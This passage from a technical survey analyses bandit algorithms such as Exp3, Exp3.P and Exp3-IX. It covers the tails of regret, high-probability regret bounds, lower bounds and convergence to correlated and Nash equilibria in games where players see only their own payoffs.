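1. In the first half, only draws of action 1 change the probabilities. The estimated total of action 1 after s draws therefore depends on s and α, but not on when the draws happened.
2. This total rises continuously with α. The adversary picks an α of at most 1/2 for which the total reaches about 3T/2 after some particular number of draws.
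3. All of these draws happen within the first half with at least a constant probability. In at least half of all runs, all but the last few are over within T/4 rounds. The number of remaining draws does not grow with T, and each has a chance of order 1/T per round, so the chance that they all come in the next T/4 rounds does not vanish as T grows.
4. In the second half, the estimated total of action 2 rises by only about T/2. Action 1 therefore keeps a probability of at most order 1/T, and with at least a constant probability the player never takes it again.
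5. The player then loses all T/2 rounds of the second half. Action 1 has lost at most T/4 in total, so regret is at least T/4.

Since expected regret is at most of order √T, the variance of regret is at least of order T². With the probability of 1/131 for Exp3, the variance is at least about T²/2,100. Regret always lies between −T and T, so its variance cannot be of higher order than T² under any rule.

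If regret could not be negative, Markov's inequality would rule out a regret of T/4 with probability 1/131 once T exceeded about 760,000.

### Which rules the theorem covers

Whether a rule satisfies the condition depends on how quickly its penalty lets the probability of an action fall. Suppose that T = 10,000, the learning rate is 1/√T, and the estimated total loss of one action exceeds the other's by 5,000. The rules then give that action the following probabilities:

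| Rule | Probability of the action | Expected draws in 5,000 rounds at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Tsallis entropy | 1/2,601 | 1.9 |
| Log barrier | 1/51 | 98 |

The *log barrier* is the penalty −Σ ln p, which rises steeply as any probability approaches zero. Under this penalty, the number of draws in the last column grows like √T, so the player keeps testing the action and the proof fails. Under the Tsallis entropy, the number of draws stays bounded as T grows, which is just enough for the theorem to apply. Pogodin and Lattimore speculate that the log barrier is more stable, but do not prove it.

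The theorem assumes a fixed learning rate. Pogodin and Lattimore believe that it extends to rates that change during play, as in the usual version of the Tsallis-INF rule that Ito and colleagues analysed, but say that the proof would be much more delicate. They also mention a similar result by Bubeck and Sellke for Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is best, given the data so far. Later work has repaired Exp3 by changing its estimates or making it explore more.

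### Would learning opponents produce such a sequence?

The adversary in these proofs fixes all the losses before round 1 and chooses α based on the player's rule and horizon. Neither Pogodin and Lattimore nor Lattimore and Szepesvári study opponents who learn, so their results are not evidence about how often ordinary play produces such loss sequences.

There is some reason to doubt that two similar learners would produce this case. The opponent has to keep the same action for about half the run and then abandon it for good, because the player's last few draws of action 1 take on the order of T rounds to arrive. An opponent who uses Hedge with a learning rate of order 1/√T usually switches much sooner. Once the player has almost stopped taking action 1, each of the opponent's actions has a nearly constant payoff. If another action's payoff is then higher by a fixed amount per round, the opponent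 will switch to it within order √T rounds, unless its current action has a large lead from earlier play.

This argument does not cover games with more players, other learning rules, or opponents who change for reasons outside the game, such as a firm whose costs rise halfway through the year.

### Payoffs that are random but stationary

Large regret can also occur when nothing changes during the run. In a *stochastic bandit*, each action's payoff comes from the same distribution in every round, as it does for a player whose opponent never changes its mixed strategy. The usual measure of regret here adds up, over all rounds, how much less the chosen action pays on average than the best action. The rest of this section calls this sum the *shortfall*, and the literature often calls it pseudo-regret. It uses average payoffs instead of the payoffs the player received, but it still varies from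 run to run because the player's choices do.

The shortfall is never negative, so good runs cannot offset bad ones and Markov's inequality applies. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the expected shortfall must grow at least in proportion to ln T for any rule that does reasonably well on every problem of a given type. For two actions whose payoffs are normal with variance 1 and whose means differ by Δ, the lower bound is about (2/Δ) ln T. Thompson sampling reaches this bound, as does KL-UCB, which takes the action with the highest plausible mean payoff given the data.

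Such rules have rare but very bad runs, as Fan and Glynn (2021) show in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*. For many continuous payoff distributions, including the normal, any rule that reaches the Lai–Robbins bound satisfies

P(shortfall > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between a small power of T and a constant fraction of T. The symbol ≈ means that the ratio of the logarithms tends to 1, so constants and logarithmic factors can differ. Markov's inequality already limits the chance of a shortfall proportional to T to order (ln T)/T, which means that the bad runs are about as likely as the small average allows. They are still much rarer than Exp3's bad runs in the example. If the probability were exactly 1/x, every tenfold range of x would add the same amount, ln 10 or about 2.3, to the expected shortfall.

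Bad runs usually start with bad luck on the best action. Let μ₁ be the mean payoff of the best action, μ₂ that of the other, and μ̃ some value below μ₂. Fan and Glynn compare the real problem with an imaginary one in which the best action's mean is μ̃. For normal payoffs, the argument goes as follows:

1. In the imaginary problem, the rule takes this action only about 2σ² ln T / (μ₂ − μ̃)² times, where σ² is the variance of the payoffs.
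2. In the real problem, the chance that the same number of payoffs average only μ̃ is about exp(−(μ₁ − μ̃)² / 2σ²) for each payoff, multiplied together.
3. The result is about T to the power −((μ₁ − μ̃)/(μ₂ − μ̃))².

If μ̃ is as far below μ₂ as μ₂ is below μ₁, the exponent is −4. If μ̃ is ten times as far below μ₂, the exponent is −1.21, and it approaches −1 as μ̃ falls further. A very large shortfall therefore most likely comes from a few very low early payoffs. Overestimating the inferior action for most of the run would take on the order of T lucky payoffs, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with a large shortfall, the average payoffs of the inferior actions look typical.

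The tail is somewhat lighter when payoffs are 0 or 1. For KL-UCB, the exponent is then −ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂). If the opponent in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.6 in every round, heads has a mean payoff of 0.6 and tails 0.4, so the exponent is −1.79. If the probability is 0.51, the exponent is −1.06.

Small errors in the assumptions make the tail heavier. If normal payoffs have twice the variance that KL-UCB assumes, the tail exponent becomes −1/2, and the expected shortfall grows at nearly the rate of √T or faster, instead of like ln T. Correlation between successive payoffs also makes the tail heavier. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected shortfall grows at nearly the rate of T^(2/3) or faster, even if the rule has the right variance. Correlation matters in games because a learning opponent's actions depend on earlier rounds.

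### The trade-off between average and tail

More exploration makes bad runs rarer. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB to explore 1 + b times as much, for any b > 0. This multiplies the expected shortfall by 1 + b and makes the tail exponent −(1 + b) or lower. With b = 1, the expected shortfall doubles and the chance of a shortfall above x falls at least as fast as about 1/x².

Making the chance of a very bad run fall exponentially requires a much weaker guarantee on expected regret. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) shows that no rule can do this if its expected regret on each fixed problem grows more slowly than every power of T. Suppose instead that a rule only needs expected regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, on the worst problem for each T. The chance of regret proportional to T can then fall like exp(−c√T)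 for some constant c > 0, and no rule that meets this requirement can have a faster rate.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, worked out the cases in between. Suppose that a rule's expected regret is of order T^α on the worst problem and T^β on each fixed problem, with α at least 1/2 and β at most α. If the player knows the horizon, the lowest possible probability that regret exceeds x on the worst problem is about

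exp( −min( x / T^(1−α), T^β ) ),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. This holds for x well above T^α, and they give a rule that achieves it. For a regret proportional to T, the formula gives:

| Expected regret, worst problem | Expected regret, fixed problem | Chance of a regret proportional to T |
|---|---|---|
| √T | logarithmic | a power of 1/T |
| √T | T^(1/4) | exp(−T^(1/4)) |
| √T | √T | exp(−√T) |
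| T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | exp(−T^(3/4)) |

The last two columns are linked because a rule needs on the order of k trials of each action to reduce the probability of wrongly discarding the best one to e^(−k), and trials of inferior actions add regret. A rule that tries an inferior action about ln T times can discard the best action with a probability of about a power of 1/T, while T^β trials reduce this probability to about exp(−T^β).

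Knowing the horizon T also lets a player make large regret less likely. On a fixed problem, the lowest possible probability of a regret above x is about exp(−T^β) if the player knows T, but only about exp(−x^β) if not. With β = 1/4 and x = √T, the exponents are of order T^(1/4) and T^(1/8). A player who does not know T has tried an inferior action only about x^β times by round x, and bad luck up to that point is enough to cause a regret of order x.

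## Algorithms built to keep regret small in almost every run

Exp3 has bad runs because its estimates can become very large when it draws a rarely taken action. Two modified rules, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX, prevent such runs by biasing their estimates in favour of rarely taken actions. Both have high-probability bounds on realised regret that grow like √T, even against opponents who react.

### Exp3.P: a bonus and forced exploration

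Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire proposed Exp3.P in 2002. To force exploration, the player ignores its weights with a small probability κ and picks one of the m actions uniformly at random, so every action has probability at least κ/m.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain why forced exploration is not enough on its own. If κ is much larger than 1/√T, the exploration adds too much regret. If κ is about 1/√T, the variance of each round's estimate can still be of order √T, which adds up to T^(3/2) over a run. The estimated total can then be off by about T^(3/4). In a run of 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000, while √T is 100.

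Exp3.P therefore also adds a bonus to the estimates. It works with payoffs instead of losses, and its estimate for action a in round t is

(payoff of a, if the player drew a, and otherwise 0, plus β) / pₜ(a).

Every action receives a bonus of β/pₜ(a) in every round, whether or not the player drew it, so the actions least likely to be drawn get the largest bonuses. The bonus matches the likely size of the estimation error. If V is the sum of 1/pₜ(a) over the run, chance can shift the estimated total by about √(2V ln(1/δ)). This is at most βV + ln(1/δ)/(2β), and the action's bonuses add up to βV. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an action's true total payoff exceeds its estimated total by at most ln(1/δ)/β.

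They set β = √(ln m/(mT)) and κ = 1.05√(m ln m/T). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the player explores uniformly in about 124 rounds, and neither probability falls below 0.6 per cent. An action at that floor gets a bonus of 0.95 per round, almost as much as the largest possible payoff, and this is the same for every m and T. With probability at least 1 − δ,

realised regret ≤ 5.15√(mT ln m) + √(mT/ln m) · ln(1/δ).

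In practice, forced exploration makes a player keep trying other actions long after it has found a good one, so if most actions are poor, its regret rises at a steady rate. Many researchers nevertheless thought that a high-probability bound was impossible without forced exploration.

### Exp3-IX: a constant in the denominator

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that forced exploration is unnecessary. Exp3-IX is Exp3 with one change. When the player draws action a, it estimates the loss as

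ℓₜ(a) / (pₜ(a) + γ)

for a small constant γ > 0, and it estimates 0 for all other actions. The player still draws from its weights alone. "IX" stands for *implicit exploration*.

The constant has little effect on common actions and a large effect on rare ones. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, Neu's setting is γ = 0.0042, which gives the following estimates for a loss of 1:

| Probability of the action | Exp3's estimate | Exp3-IX's estimate | Average of Exp3-IX's estimate over draws |
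|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 71 | 0.71 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 235 | 0.02 |

Exp3's estimates always average 1. Exp3-IX's estimates average less than 1, but none can exceed 1/γ, or 240. In the earlier example of one unlucky draw, Exp3-IX would have estimated 70 instead of 3,000. The player would have returned to the better action about 2,900 rounds sooner and ended with a regret of about −240 instead of 2,690.

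Kocák, Neu, Valko and Munos introduced implicit exploration in 2014, in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*. They studied players who also see the losses of some related actions, such as a website that learns from a click on one sports car about interest in others. With an earlier rule for this problem, the player had to know in advance which losses each action would reveal in order to decide how to explore. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, describes implicit exploration as "merely pretending to explore". It reduces the variance of the loss estimates by biasing the estimates themselves, rather than the player's draws as explicit exploration does.

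### Neu's proof

Let L(a) be the true total loss of action a and L̃(a) the total that Exp3-IX estimates. The main step is to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action satisfies

L̃(a) − L(a) ≤ ln(m/δ) / (2γ).

For a single action, let p be its probability in a round and ℓ its loss.

1. If the player draws the action, the estimate is ℓ/(p + γ). This is at most ℓ/(p + γℓ), because ℓ ≤ 1. The inequality z/(1 + z/2) ≤ ln(1 + z), with z = 2γℓ/p, then shows that the estimate is at most ln(1 + 2γℓ/p)/(2γ).
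2. Therefore exp(2γ × estimate) is at most 1 + 2γℓ/p if the player draws the action, and it is 1 otherwise. Since the player draws it with probability p, the average is at most 1 + 2γℓ, which is at most exp(2γℓ).
3. Let Zₜ = exp(2γ × (estimated total − true total)) after t rounds. By step 2, the average of the next value, given the past, is never above the current one. Such a sequence is a *supermartingale*. It starts at 1, so the average of Z_T is at most 1.
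4. By Markov's inequality, Z_T reaches m/δ with probability at most δ/m. This is the same event as the estimated total exceeding the true one by ln(m/δ)/(2γ). Adding up the failure probabilities of the m actions gives the result.

The argument would fail for Exp3 at step 2. With a loss of 1, p = 1/10,000 and γ = 0.0042, step 2 requires the average of exp(2γ × estimate) to be at most 1.008. The average is about 10³² for Exp3's estimate and 1.0006 for Exp3-IX's.

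The proof controls errors in one direction only, since an estimated total can be far too low. To see why this is enough, compare the regret inequality with the one for Exp3. In every run and for every action a,

(player's total loss) − L(a) ≤ (ln m)/η + (η/2 + γ) Σ_b L̃(b) + [ L̃(a) − L(a) ].

The only difference from Exp3 is the extra γ, which accounts for the player underestimating its own losses. The estimated totals appear on the right with positive signs, so only overestimates can do harm. The supermartingale argument bounds the bracket, and a version of it that covers all actions together bounds the sum. Neu sets η = 2γ = √(2 ln m/(mT)) and concludes that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

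realised regret ≤ 2√(2mT ln m) + (√(2mT/ln m) + 1) · ln(2/δ).

The proof does not require the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality or a bound on the variance of the estimates. It also works for other estimates, including the logarithm in step 1. A player who does not know the horizon T can use η = 2γ = √(ln m/(mt)) in round t, which roughly doubles the number of rounds needed for a given regret per round. Neu's result was the first high-probability bound for a bandit rule of this kind that does not require knowing T.

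### The cost in rounds

For a player with ten actions, Exp3's pseudo-regret bound falls to 0.05 per round after about 18,400 rounds. Neu's bound for Exp3-IX at δ = 0.05 takes about 239,000 rounds to reach the same level, 13 times as many, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound for Exp3.P takes about 383,000.

Part of the factor of 13 comes from how Neu states the theorem. The last inequality in the proof multiplies ln(2/δ) by √(mT/(2 ln m)), half the multiplier in the theorem. With the smaller multiplier, 145,000 rounds are enough, about eight times as many as for Exp3.

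The remaining factor of eight has two sources. The first is the move from Exp3's pseudo-regret bound to Exp3-IX's bound on expected regret, 2√(2mT ln m), which *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) uses for players whose payoffs are noisy. This bound follows from step 3 of Neu's proof because exp(2γ(L̃(a) − L(a))) averages at most 1 for each action, so the largest of the m errors averages at most (ln m)/(2γ). It is twice Exp3's bound and so takes four times as many rounds, about 73,700, but it covers expected regret against opponents who react. The second source is the move from the average to 95 per cent of runs, which takes about twice as many rounds again.

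These figures compare only guarantees, so they do not imply that Exp3-IX learns more slowly than Exp3. On the sequences where Exp3 has regret of T/4, Exp3-IX has much lower regret in the bad runs.

### An experiment with a shift at half time

Neu compared Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on a problem with ten actions and a million rounds. Each loss was randomly 0 or 1, with these averages:

| Action | First 500,000 rounds | Last 500,000 rounds |
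|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Action 10 is the worst in the first half, but it overtakes action 9 at about round 833,000 and ends with the lowest total loss. A player who settles on action 9 and never switches has a regret of about 50,000. The losses have the same pattern as the sequences on which Exp3 fails.

Neu multiplied each rule's theoretical learning rate by factors from 0.01 to 100, ran each setting 50 times, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of regret halfway through and at the end. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P and handled the shift much more reliably than Exp3.

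If action 10's probability has fallen to one in a million and the player draws it and loses, Exp3 adds a million to its estimated total loss. Action 9's total grows by 0.4 per round, so action 10 would not recover within the run. Exp3-IX, with γ about 0.00034 at the theoretical learning rate, adds about 2,900, and action 9's total grows by that much in roughly 7,300 rounds.

Fifty runs are enough to compare averages, but not to measure rare failures. An event with a probability of 1/131, the figure in Lattimore and Szepesvári's theorem about Exp3, would not occur in 68 per cent of sets of 50 runs. The evidence that Exp3-IX avoids very bad runs therefore comes mainly from its proven regret bound.

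Neu also noticed that Exp3-IX took every action roughly √T times in several experiments, although the rule doesn't require this. The bias in the estimates can explain it. On average, the estimated total of an action with loss 0.5 and probability p grows by 0.5p/(p + γ) per round, while that of action 9 grows by about 0.4. The two rates are equal when p = 4γ, and the action's probability tends to fall when it is above this value and rise when it is below. The player should therefore take each such action about 4γT ≈ 1,400 times in a million rounds, which is close to √T = 1,000. If the best action's losses are all zero, the probabilities of the others keep falling instead.

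### One failure probability or all of them

Neu's theorem holds for every δ at once, because η and γ do not depend on δ. The bound then grows in proportion to ln(1/δ). A player who cares about one particular δ can use it to set the rule. With η = 2γ = √(ln(2m²/δ)/(mT)), the last inequality of Neu's proof gives

realised regret ≤ 2√(mT ln(2m²/δ)) + ln(2/δ),

which grows only like √(ln(1/δ)). Neu states this in the slightly weaker form 2√(2mT ln(m/δ)), where the best earlier constant was 5.15 in place of 2√2. For one player with ten actions and a regret of 0.05 per round, the proof's inequality gives these horizons:

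| Exp3-IX | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting for every δ | 145,000 | 246,000 | 489,000 |
| Setting chosen for this δ | 133,000 | 196,000 | 306,000 |

The choice hardly matters at δ = 0.05, but at δ = 10⁻⁶ the specialised setting needs over a third fewer rounds. It achieves this by exploring more, which weakens its bound at ordinary failure probabilities. A bound that holds for all δ is also more convenient for theory, because integrating it over δ gives a bound on expected regret, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi do for Exp3.P.

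Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, proved that little improvement is possible on either kind of bound. For any bandit rule, any δ below 1/4 and a long enough horizon, there is a loss sequence on which

realised regret ≥ (1/27) √((m − 1)T ln(1/(4δ)))

with probability at least δ/2. The proof compares several versions of the same problem:

1. All actions share the same random loss in each round, except that action 1 is always better by Δ. In another version, some action i is better still, by 2Δ.
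2. The player can tell the two versions apart only by taking action i. In the original version there is always some i that it takes at most T/(m − 1) times on average.
3. With so few observations, the player cannot reduce its chance of confusing the versions below about exp(−Δ²T/m), leaving out constants in the exponent. If Δ is of order √(m ln(1/δ)/T), that chance is of order δ.
4. A player who confuses them takes the wrong action in at least half the rounds and has a regret of at least ΔT/4.

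These sequences do not look especially hard for the player, because the same action is best in every round and the losses within a round differ by very little. With full information, a player could keep regret on such a sequence bounded, however many rounds are played.

Their other theorem applies to rules whose expected regret is at most C√((m − 1)T) on every sequence. Such a rule cannot take inferior actions very often, so it has even fewer observations with which to correct a mistake, and Δ can be larger. For small δ and large enough T, there is a sequence on which regret is at least

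√((m − 1)T) · ln(1/(4δ)) / (203C)

with probability at least δ/2. The logarithm is now outside the square root. It follows that no rule can have a bound of order √(mT) · (ln(1/δ))^q for all δ at once, for any power q below 1. A rule set for one very small δ can have a square root at that δ because its own expected regret is larger, which makes C larger. Stochastic bandits have a similar trade-off between average regret and the chance of a very bad run.

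The lower bounds establish the rate of growth but not the constants. With ten actions, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the bound for arbitrary rules guarantees that there is a sequence on which regret is at least 45 in 2.5 per cent of runs. The corresponding upper limit from Neu's proof is about 6,300.

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore's lower bound needs only loss sequences that are fixed in advance. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) proves a matching high-probability lower bound for players who take a fixed number of actions at once, using an adversary that reacts to the player. The adversary lowers the losses of some actions and removes each reduction once the player has taken that action a certain number of times.

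### From one player to a game

Opponents in a game react, so a bound on pseudo-regret does not limit expected regret or the regret of a single run. Neu's theorem bounds realised regret directly and allows losses that depend on the player's past actions. In a game, losses also depend on the actions the other players draw in the same round, so they are not fixed when the player chooses. The proof still works because the player draws independently of the others, so step 2 holds conditional on their current draws. Each player can therefore use Exp3-IX knowing only its own actions and payoffs.

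If all n players do so, each with a failure probability of δ/n, the empirical distribution of play is an ε-CCE in that run with probability at least 1 − δ. For two players with ten actions each, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, Neu's theorem as stated requires about 281,000 rounds, and the sharper constant from its proof reduces this to 161,000. Hedge with full information needs 2,364, so the guarantee takes 68 times as many rounds when players see only their own payoffs. Adding players has a much smaller effect. With the sharper constant, a hundred players need about 266,000 rounds.

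### Correlated equilibrium in a single run

Small regret against fixed actions leads only to a CCE. For a correlated equilibrium, every player needs small swap regret. Huang and Pan (2023), in *A Near-optimal High-probability Swap-regret Upper Bound for Multi-agent Bandits*, give a bandit rule, LCE-IX, with a high-probability bound on realised swap regret. It builds on a construction by Blum and Mansour from 2007:

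1. The player runs m copies of Exp3-IX, one for each action. Copy j recommends a mixed strategy qⱼ to use in place of action j.
2. The player finds a mixed strategy p that the replacements leave unchanged. Drawing j from p and then an action from qⱼ gives each action the same probability as drawing directly from p.
3. The player draws an action a from p and observes its loss. Copy j receives a share p(j)qⱼ(a)/p(a) of the loss, which is the probability that the draw came through that copy.
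4. Each copy divides its share by qⱼ(a) + γ and updates its weights.

On average, the player's swap regret equals the sum of the copies' ordinary regrets, because the copies' recommendations are the player's strategy. In a single run the two can differ, since the player takes only one action per round. Neu's inequality for separate copies is therefore not enough, so Huang and Pan prove a version that treats all m copies together. They acknowledge that Nishant Mehta found an issue in this lemma, and they have since fixed it.

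With learning rates that do not depend on δ or T, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

realised swap regret ≤ 4m√(T ln m) + (1 + m√(T/ln m)) · ln(1/δ).

If every player uses LCE-IX, the empirical distribution of play in that run is an ε-correlated equilibrium with high probability after a number of rounds of order m² ln(mn/δ)/ε². For two players with ten actions each, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 2.9 million rounds. Neu's theorem for an unknown horizon requires 561,000 rounds for a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the stronger equilibrium takes about five times as long to guarantee. The best lower bound Huang and Pan know, from Ito (2020), is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √m. Ito's bound assumes full information, so the true rate for bandits may be higher.

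Huang and Pan describe their result as the first near-optimal high-probability bound on realised swap regret. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) had already bounded a weighted form of this regret with high probability, as one step in a proof about games with changing states.

Huang and Pan tested LCE-IX on a game between two wireless devices that share a channel and cannot observe each other. In each round a device waits, for a payoff of 0, or transmits. A device that transmits alone gets 0.8, and if both transmit, each gets −0.2. After 10,000 rounds, the joint actions had these frequencies:

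| | Device 2 waits | Device 2 transmits |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 waits | 0.0088 | 0.4501 |
| Device 1 transmits | 0.4501 | 0.0910 |

To check for a correlated equilibrium, they computed what device 1 would gain by transmitting whenever it had waited. The gain is 0.0088 × 0.8 − 0.4501 × 0.2 = −0.083, so device 1 would do worse. Transmitting less would not help either, and the game is symmetric, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Each device earned about 0.34 per round, compared with 0.4 under a perfect schedule. The same rule without γ took longer to reach this pattern, while a rule with full-information feedback was faster than both.

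The results are averages over 100 independent experiments, so this check applies roughly to the run-averaged distribution. The check would give the same result if device 1 did nearly all the transmitting in half of the runs and device 2 in the other half. Each of those runs would also be close to equilibrium in this game, because one device always transmitting while the other waits is a Nash equilibrium. In other games, single runs could be far from equilibrium even when their average is close, so a test of the single-run theorem would have to compute the gap separately for each run.

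### Later uses

Recent work uses both rules as ready-made components, including in algorithms designed to make the players' current strategies converge. In the Markov games that Mu and colleagues study, an action affects both the immediate payoff and the next state. A player can work out the immediate payoff of every action from aggregate information, such as total electricity demand, but sees the next state only for the action it took. Their algorithm therefore uses full information for the immediate payoffs and Exp3-IX's implicit exploration estimate for the value of what follows.

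For a game with S states, m actions and H steps per episode, Mu and colleagues prove that the players need on the order of SmH⁵/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to find an ε-CCE with a chosen probability. For a correlated equilibrium, the bound has m² in place of m. As with the averaged product distribution, the guarantee applies to a mixture of the strategies that the players used while learning, not to the actions they took.

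Outside games, two papers use these rules to calibrate predictions from partial feedback. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses Exp3-IX to learn when a generator should decline to answer. It uses this rule because the feedback may depend on the learner's past choices and the bound has to hold with high probability. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) uses Exp3.P with the parameter setting that covers every δ.

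Neu's proof requires learning rates that are fixed in advance, so Neu left open whether a high-probability bound could also adapt to easy data. *Bias no more* (2020) gives such bounds for bandits and for decision problems with changing states.

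## When the strategies themselves must converge

All the bounds so far limit an average over the rounds of a run. If both players of a zero-sum game use Exp3-IX, for example, their average strategies after t rounds are within order 1/√t of a Nash equilibrium with high probability, but the strategies they use in round t may be far from one. In Example B, the average strategies form an equilibrium in every run, but from round 2 on each player's next action is certain, so the exploitability gap of the current strategies is 1.

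A player who has to rely on its strategy while still learning needs the current strategies to approach equilibrium, a property called *last-iterate convergence*. Averages can also be hard to compute. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of strategies represented by a neural network, which there is no clear way to average.

With exact feedback, optimistic methods can make the current strategies converge as fast as their averages. Under bandit feedback this is impossible, and the best rate depends on whether the guarantee holds in expectation or with high probability. For Hedge, moving from an expected to a high-probability bound multiplied the number of rounds by a factor that did not depend on the target gap. For current strategies under bandit feedback, the move changes the exponent of the target gap, so the factor grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

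### A rule that rewards mixing

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved the first such rate for players who see only their own payoffs. Their rule is *uncoupled*: the players do not communicate, share random numbers or see each other's actions. Each player uses a modified Exp3-IX, and round t goes like this:

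1. The player draws an action from its mixed strategy pₜ and observes the loss.
2. It estimates each action's loss as Exp3-IX does, with γₜ as the constant in the denominator.
3. It adds τₜ ln pₜ(a) to the estimate of every action a. The logarithm is most negative for rare actions, so rare actions now look better.
4. It updates its probabilities as Hedge does, with learning rate ηₜ, but keeps each of them above a small floor.

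Step 3 in effect changes the game by giving each player a small reward for mixing. The changed game has a single equilibrium, and each update pulls the strategies towards it instead of letting them circle. This equilibrium has an exploitability gap of order τₜ in the original game, so τₜ has to shrink over time.

Write Gₜ for the exploitability gap in round t, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the changed game's equilibrium and the current strategies. Then Gₜ is at most of order √D + τₜ. Leaving out logarithms, three kinds of error keep D above zero:

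- The constant γₜ biases the estimates, which adds γₜ/τₜ.
- Chance overestimates add ηₜ/γₜ.
- The changed game's equilibrium moves as τₜ falls, which adds 1/(tηₜτₜ).

None of these should exceed τₜ², or √D would dominate the gap. This requires γₜ = τₜ³, ηₜ = τₜ⁵ and τₜ = t^(−1/8), the settings Cai and colleagues use. They prove that, with high probability, Gₜ is at most of order t^(−1/8) in all rounds.

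For the mean of Gₜ over runs, the rate improves to t^(−1/6). Plain importance-weighted estimates are correct on average, so a player who cares only about the mean can set γₜ to zero. In the same calculation, chance errors then add ηₜ/τₜ, and the best choice becomes τₜ = t^(−1/6).

Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 10⁸ rounds with high probability and 10⁶ on average. A gap of 0.01 takes 10¹⁶ and 10¹² rounds, so the ratio between them rises from 100 to 10,000. The best lower bound at the time was t^(−1/2), which would have allowed a gap of 0.1 after about 100 rounds. Cai and colleagues left the true rate as an open question.

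### An opponent near equilibrium gives little information

In 2025 Fiegel and colleagues answered most of that question. They measure the gap by its p-th moment, (E[Gₜ^p])^(1/p), which is the mean for p = 1 and the root mean square for p = 2. Larger values of p give more weight to rare bad runs. If the gap is 1 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest, the mean is 0.01 and the root mean square is 0.1. They show that for p between 0 and 2, no uncoupled rule can guarantee a better rate than t^(−1/(2+p)).

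The proof uses a noisy version of matching pennies with two actions per player. Player 1 loses a round with these probabilities, where θ is a small number that the players do not know:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 2/3 − θ | 1/3 + θ |
| Player 1 shows tails | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In equilibrium, Player 2 plays its two actions with equal probability, whatever θ is. Player 1 should show heads with probability 1/(2 − 6θ), which is 0.59 if θ = 0.05 and 0.43 if θ = −0.05. Player 1 therefore has to learn the sign of θ. If its probability of heads is on the wrong side of 1/2, the gap is at least |θ|/2.

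If player 2 shows heads with probability 1/2 + d, player 1 loses with probability 1/2 + d/3 − 2dθ when it shows heads and 1/2 − d/3 when it shows tails. At d = 0 both are 1/2, so player 1 learns nothing about θ. Otherwise its only clue is that its chance of losing with heads differs by 4dθ between the two possible signs. For θ = ±0.05, the number of tries of heads that it needs is of this order:

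| Player 2's deviation d | Difference in player 1's chance of losing | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 250,000 |

As player 2's strategy converges, player 1 learns more slowly, which limits the rate. To derive the limit, suppose that the p-th moment of the gap shrinks like t^(−r).

1. Player 2's deviation dₜ is at most three times the gap when θ = 0, so |dₜ|^p averages at most order t^(−rp).
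2. Because |dₜ| is below 1 and p is at most 2, dₜ² is no larger than |dₜ|^p. Over T rounds, the squares therefore add up to at most order T^(1−rp) on average.
3. Player 1 can tell the sign of θ only when θ² times this sum reaches a constant. A θ of order T^(−(1−rp)/2) is still hidden at round T.
4. Player 1 then leans the wrong way with at least a constant probability, which leaves a gap of order θ. So r is at most (1 − rp)/2, and this rearranges to r ≤ 1/(2 + p).

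The best possible rate is therefore t^(−1/3) for the mean and t^(−1/4) for the root mean square. Higher moments are at least as large as the second, so they cannot shrink faster than t^(−1/4) either.

The bound assumes that player 1 never sees player 2's actions. Fiegel and colleagues state this explicitly because players could in principle signal to each other through their actions, which makes "no communication" hard to define mathematically.

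### Explore or exploit

Step 2 of the argument loses nothing if player 2's deviation is always either zero or large. Occasional large deviations are therefore an efficient way to give the opponent information, and a simple scheme of Fiegel and colleagues reaches the best rate in this way. Each player keeps a copy of Exp3-IX, and in round t the players do one of two things:

- With probability t^(−a), both explore. Each plays one round of its Exp3-IX and updates it.
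- Otherwise, both exploit. Each plays the average of the strategies that its Exp3-IX has used so far.

By round t the players have explored about t^(1−a)/(1 − a) times. The average strategies of Exp3-IX have a gap of order 1/√k after k rounds, so the gap in an exploiting round is of order t^(−(1−a)/2). In an exploring round the gap may be as large as 1. The average of Gₜ^p is then at most of order t^(−a) + t^(−p(1−a)/2), and taking the p-th root gives

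t^(−a/p) + t^(−(1−a)/2).

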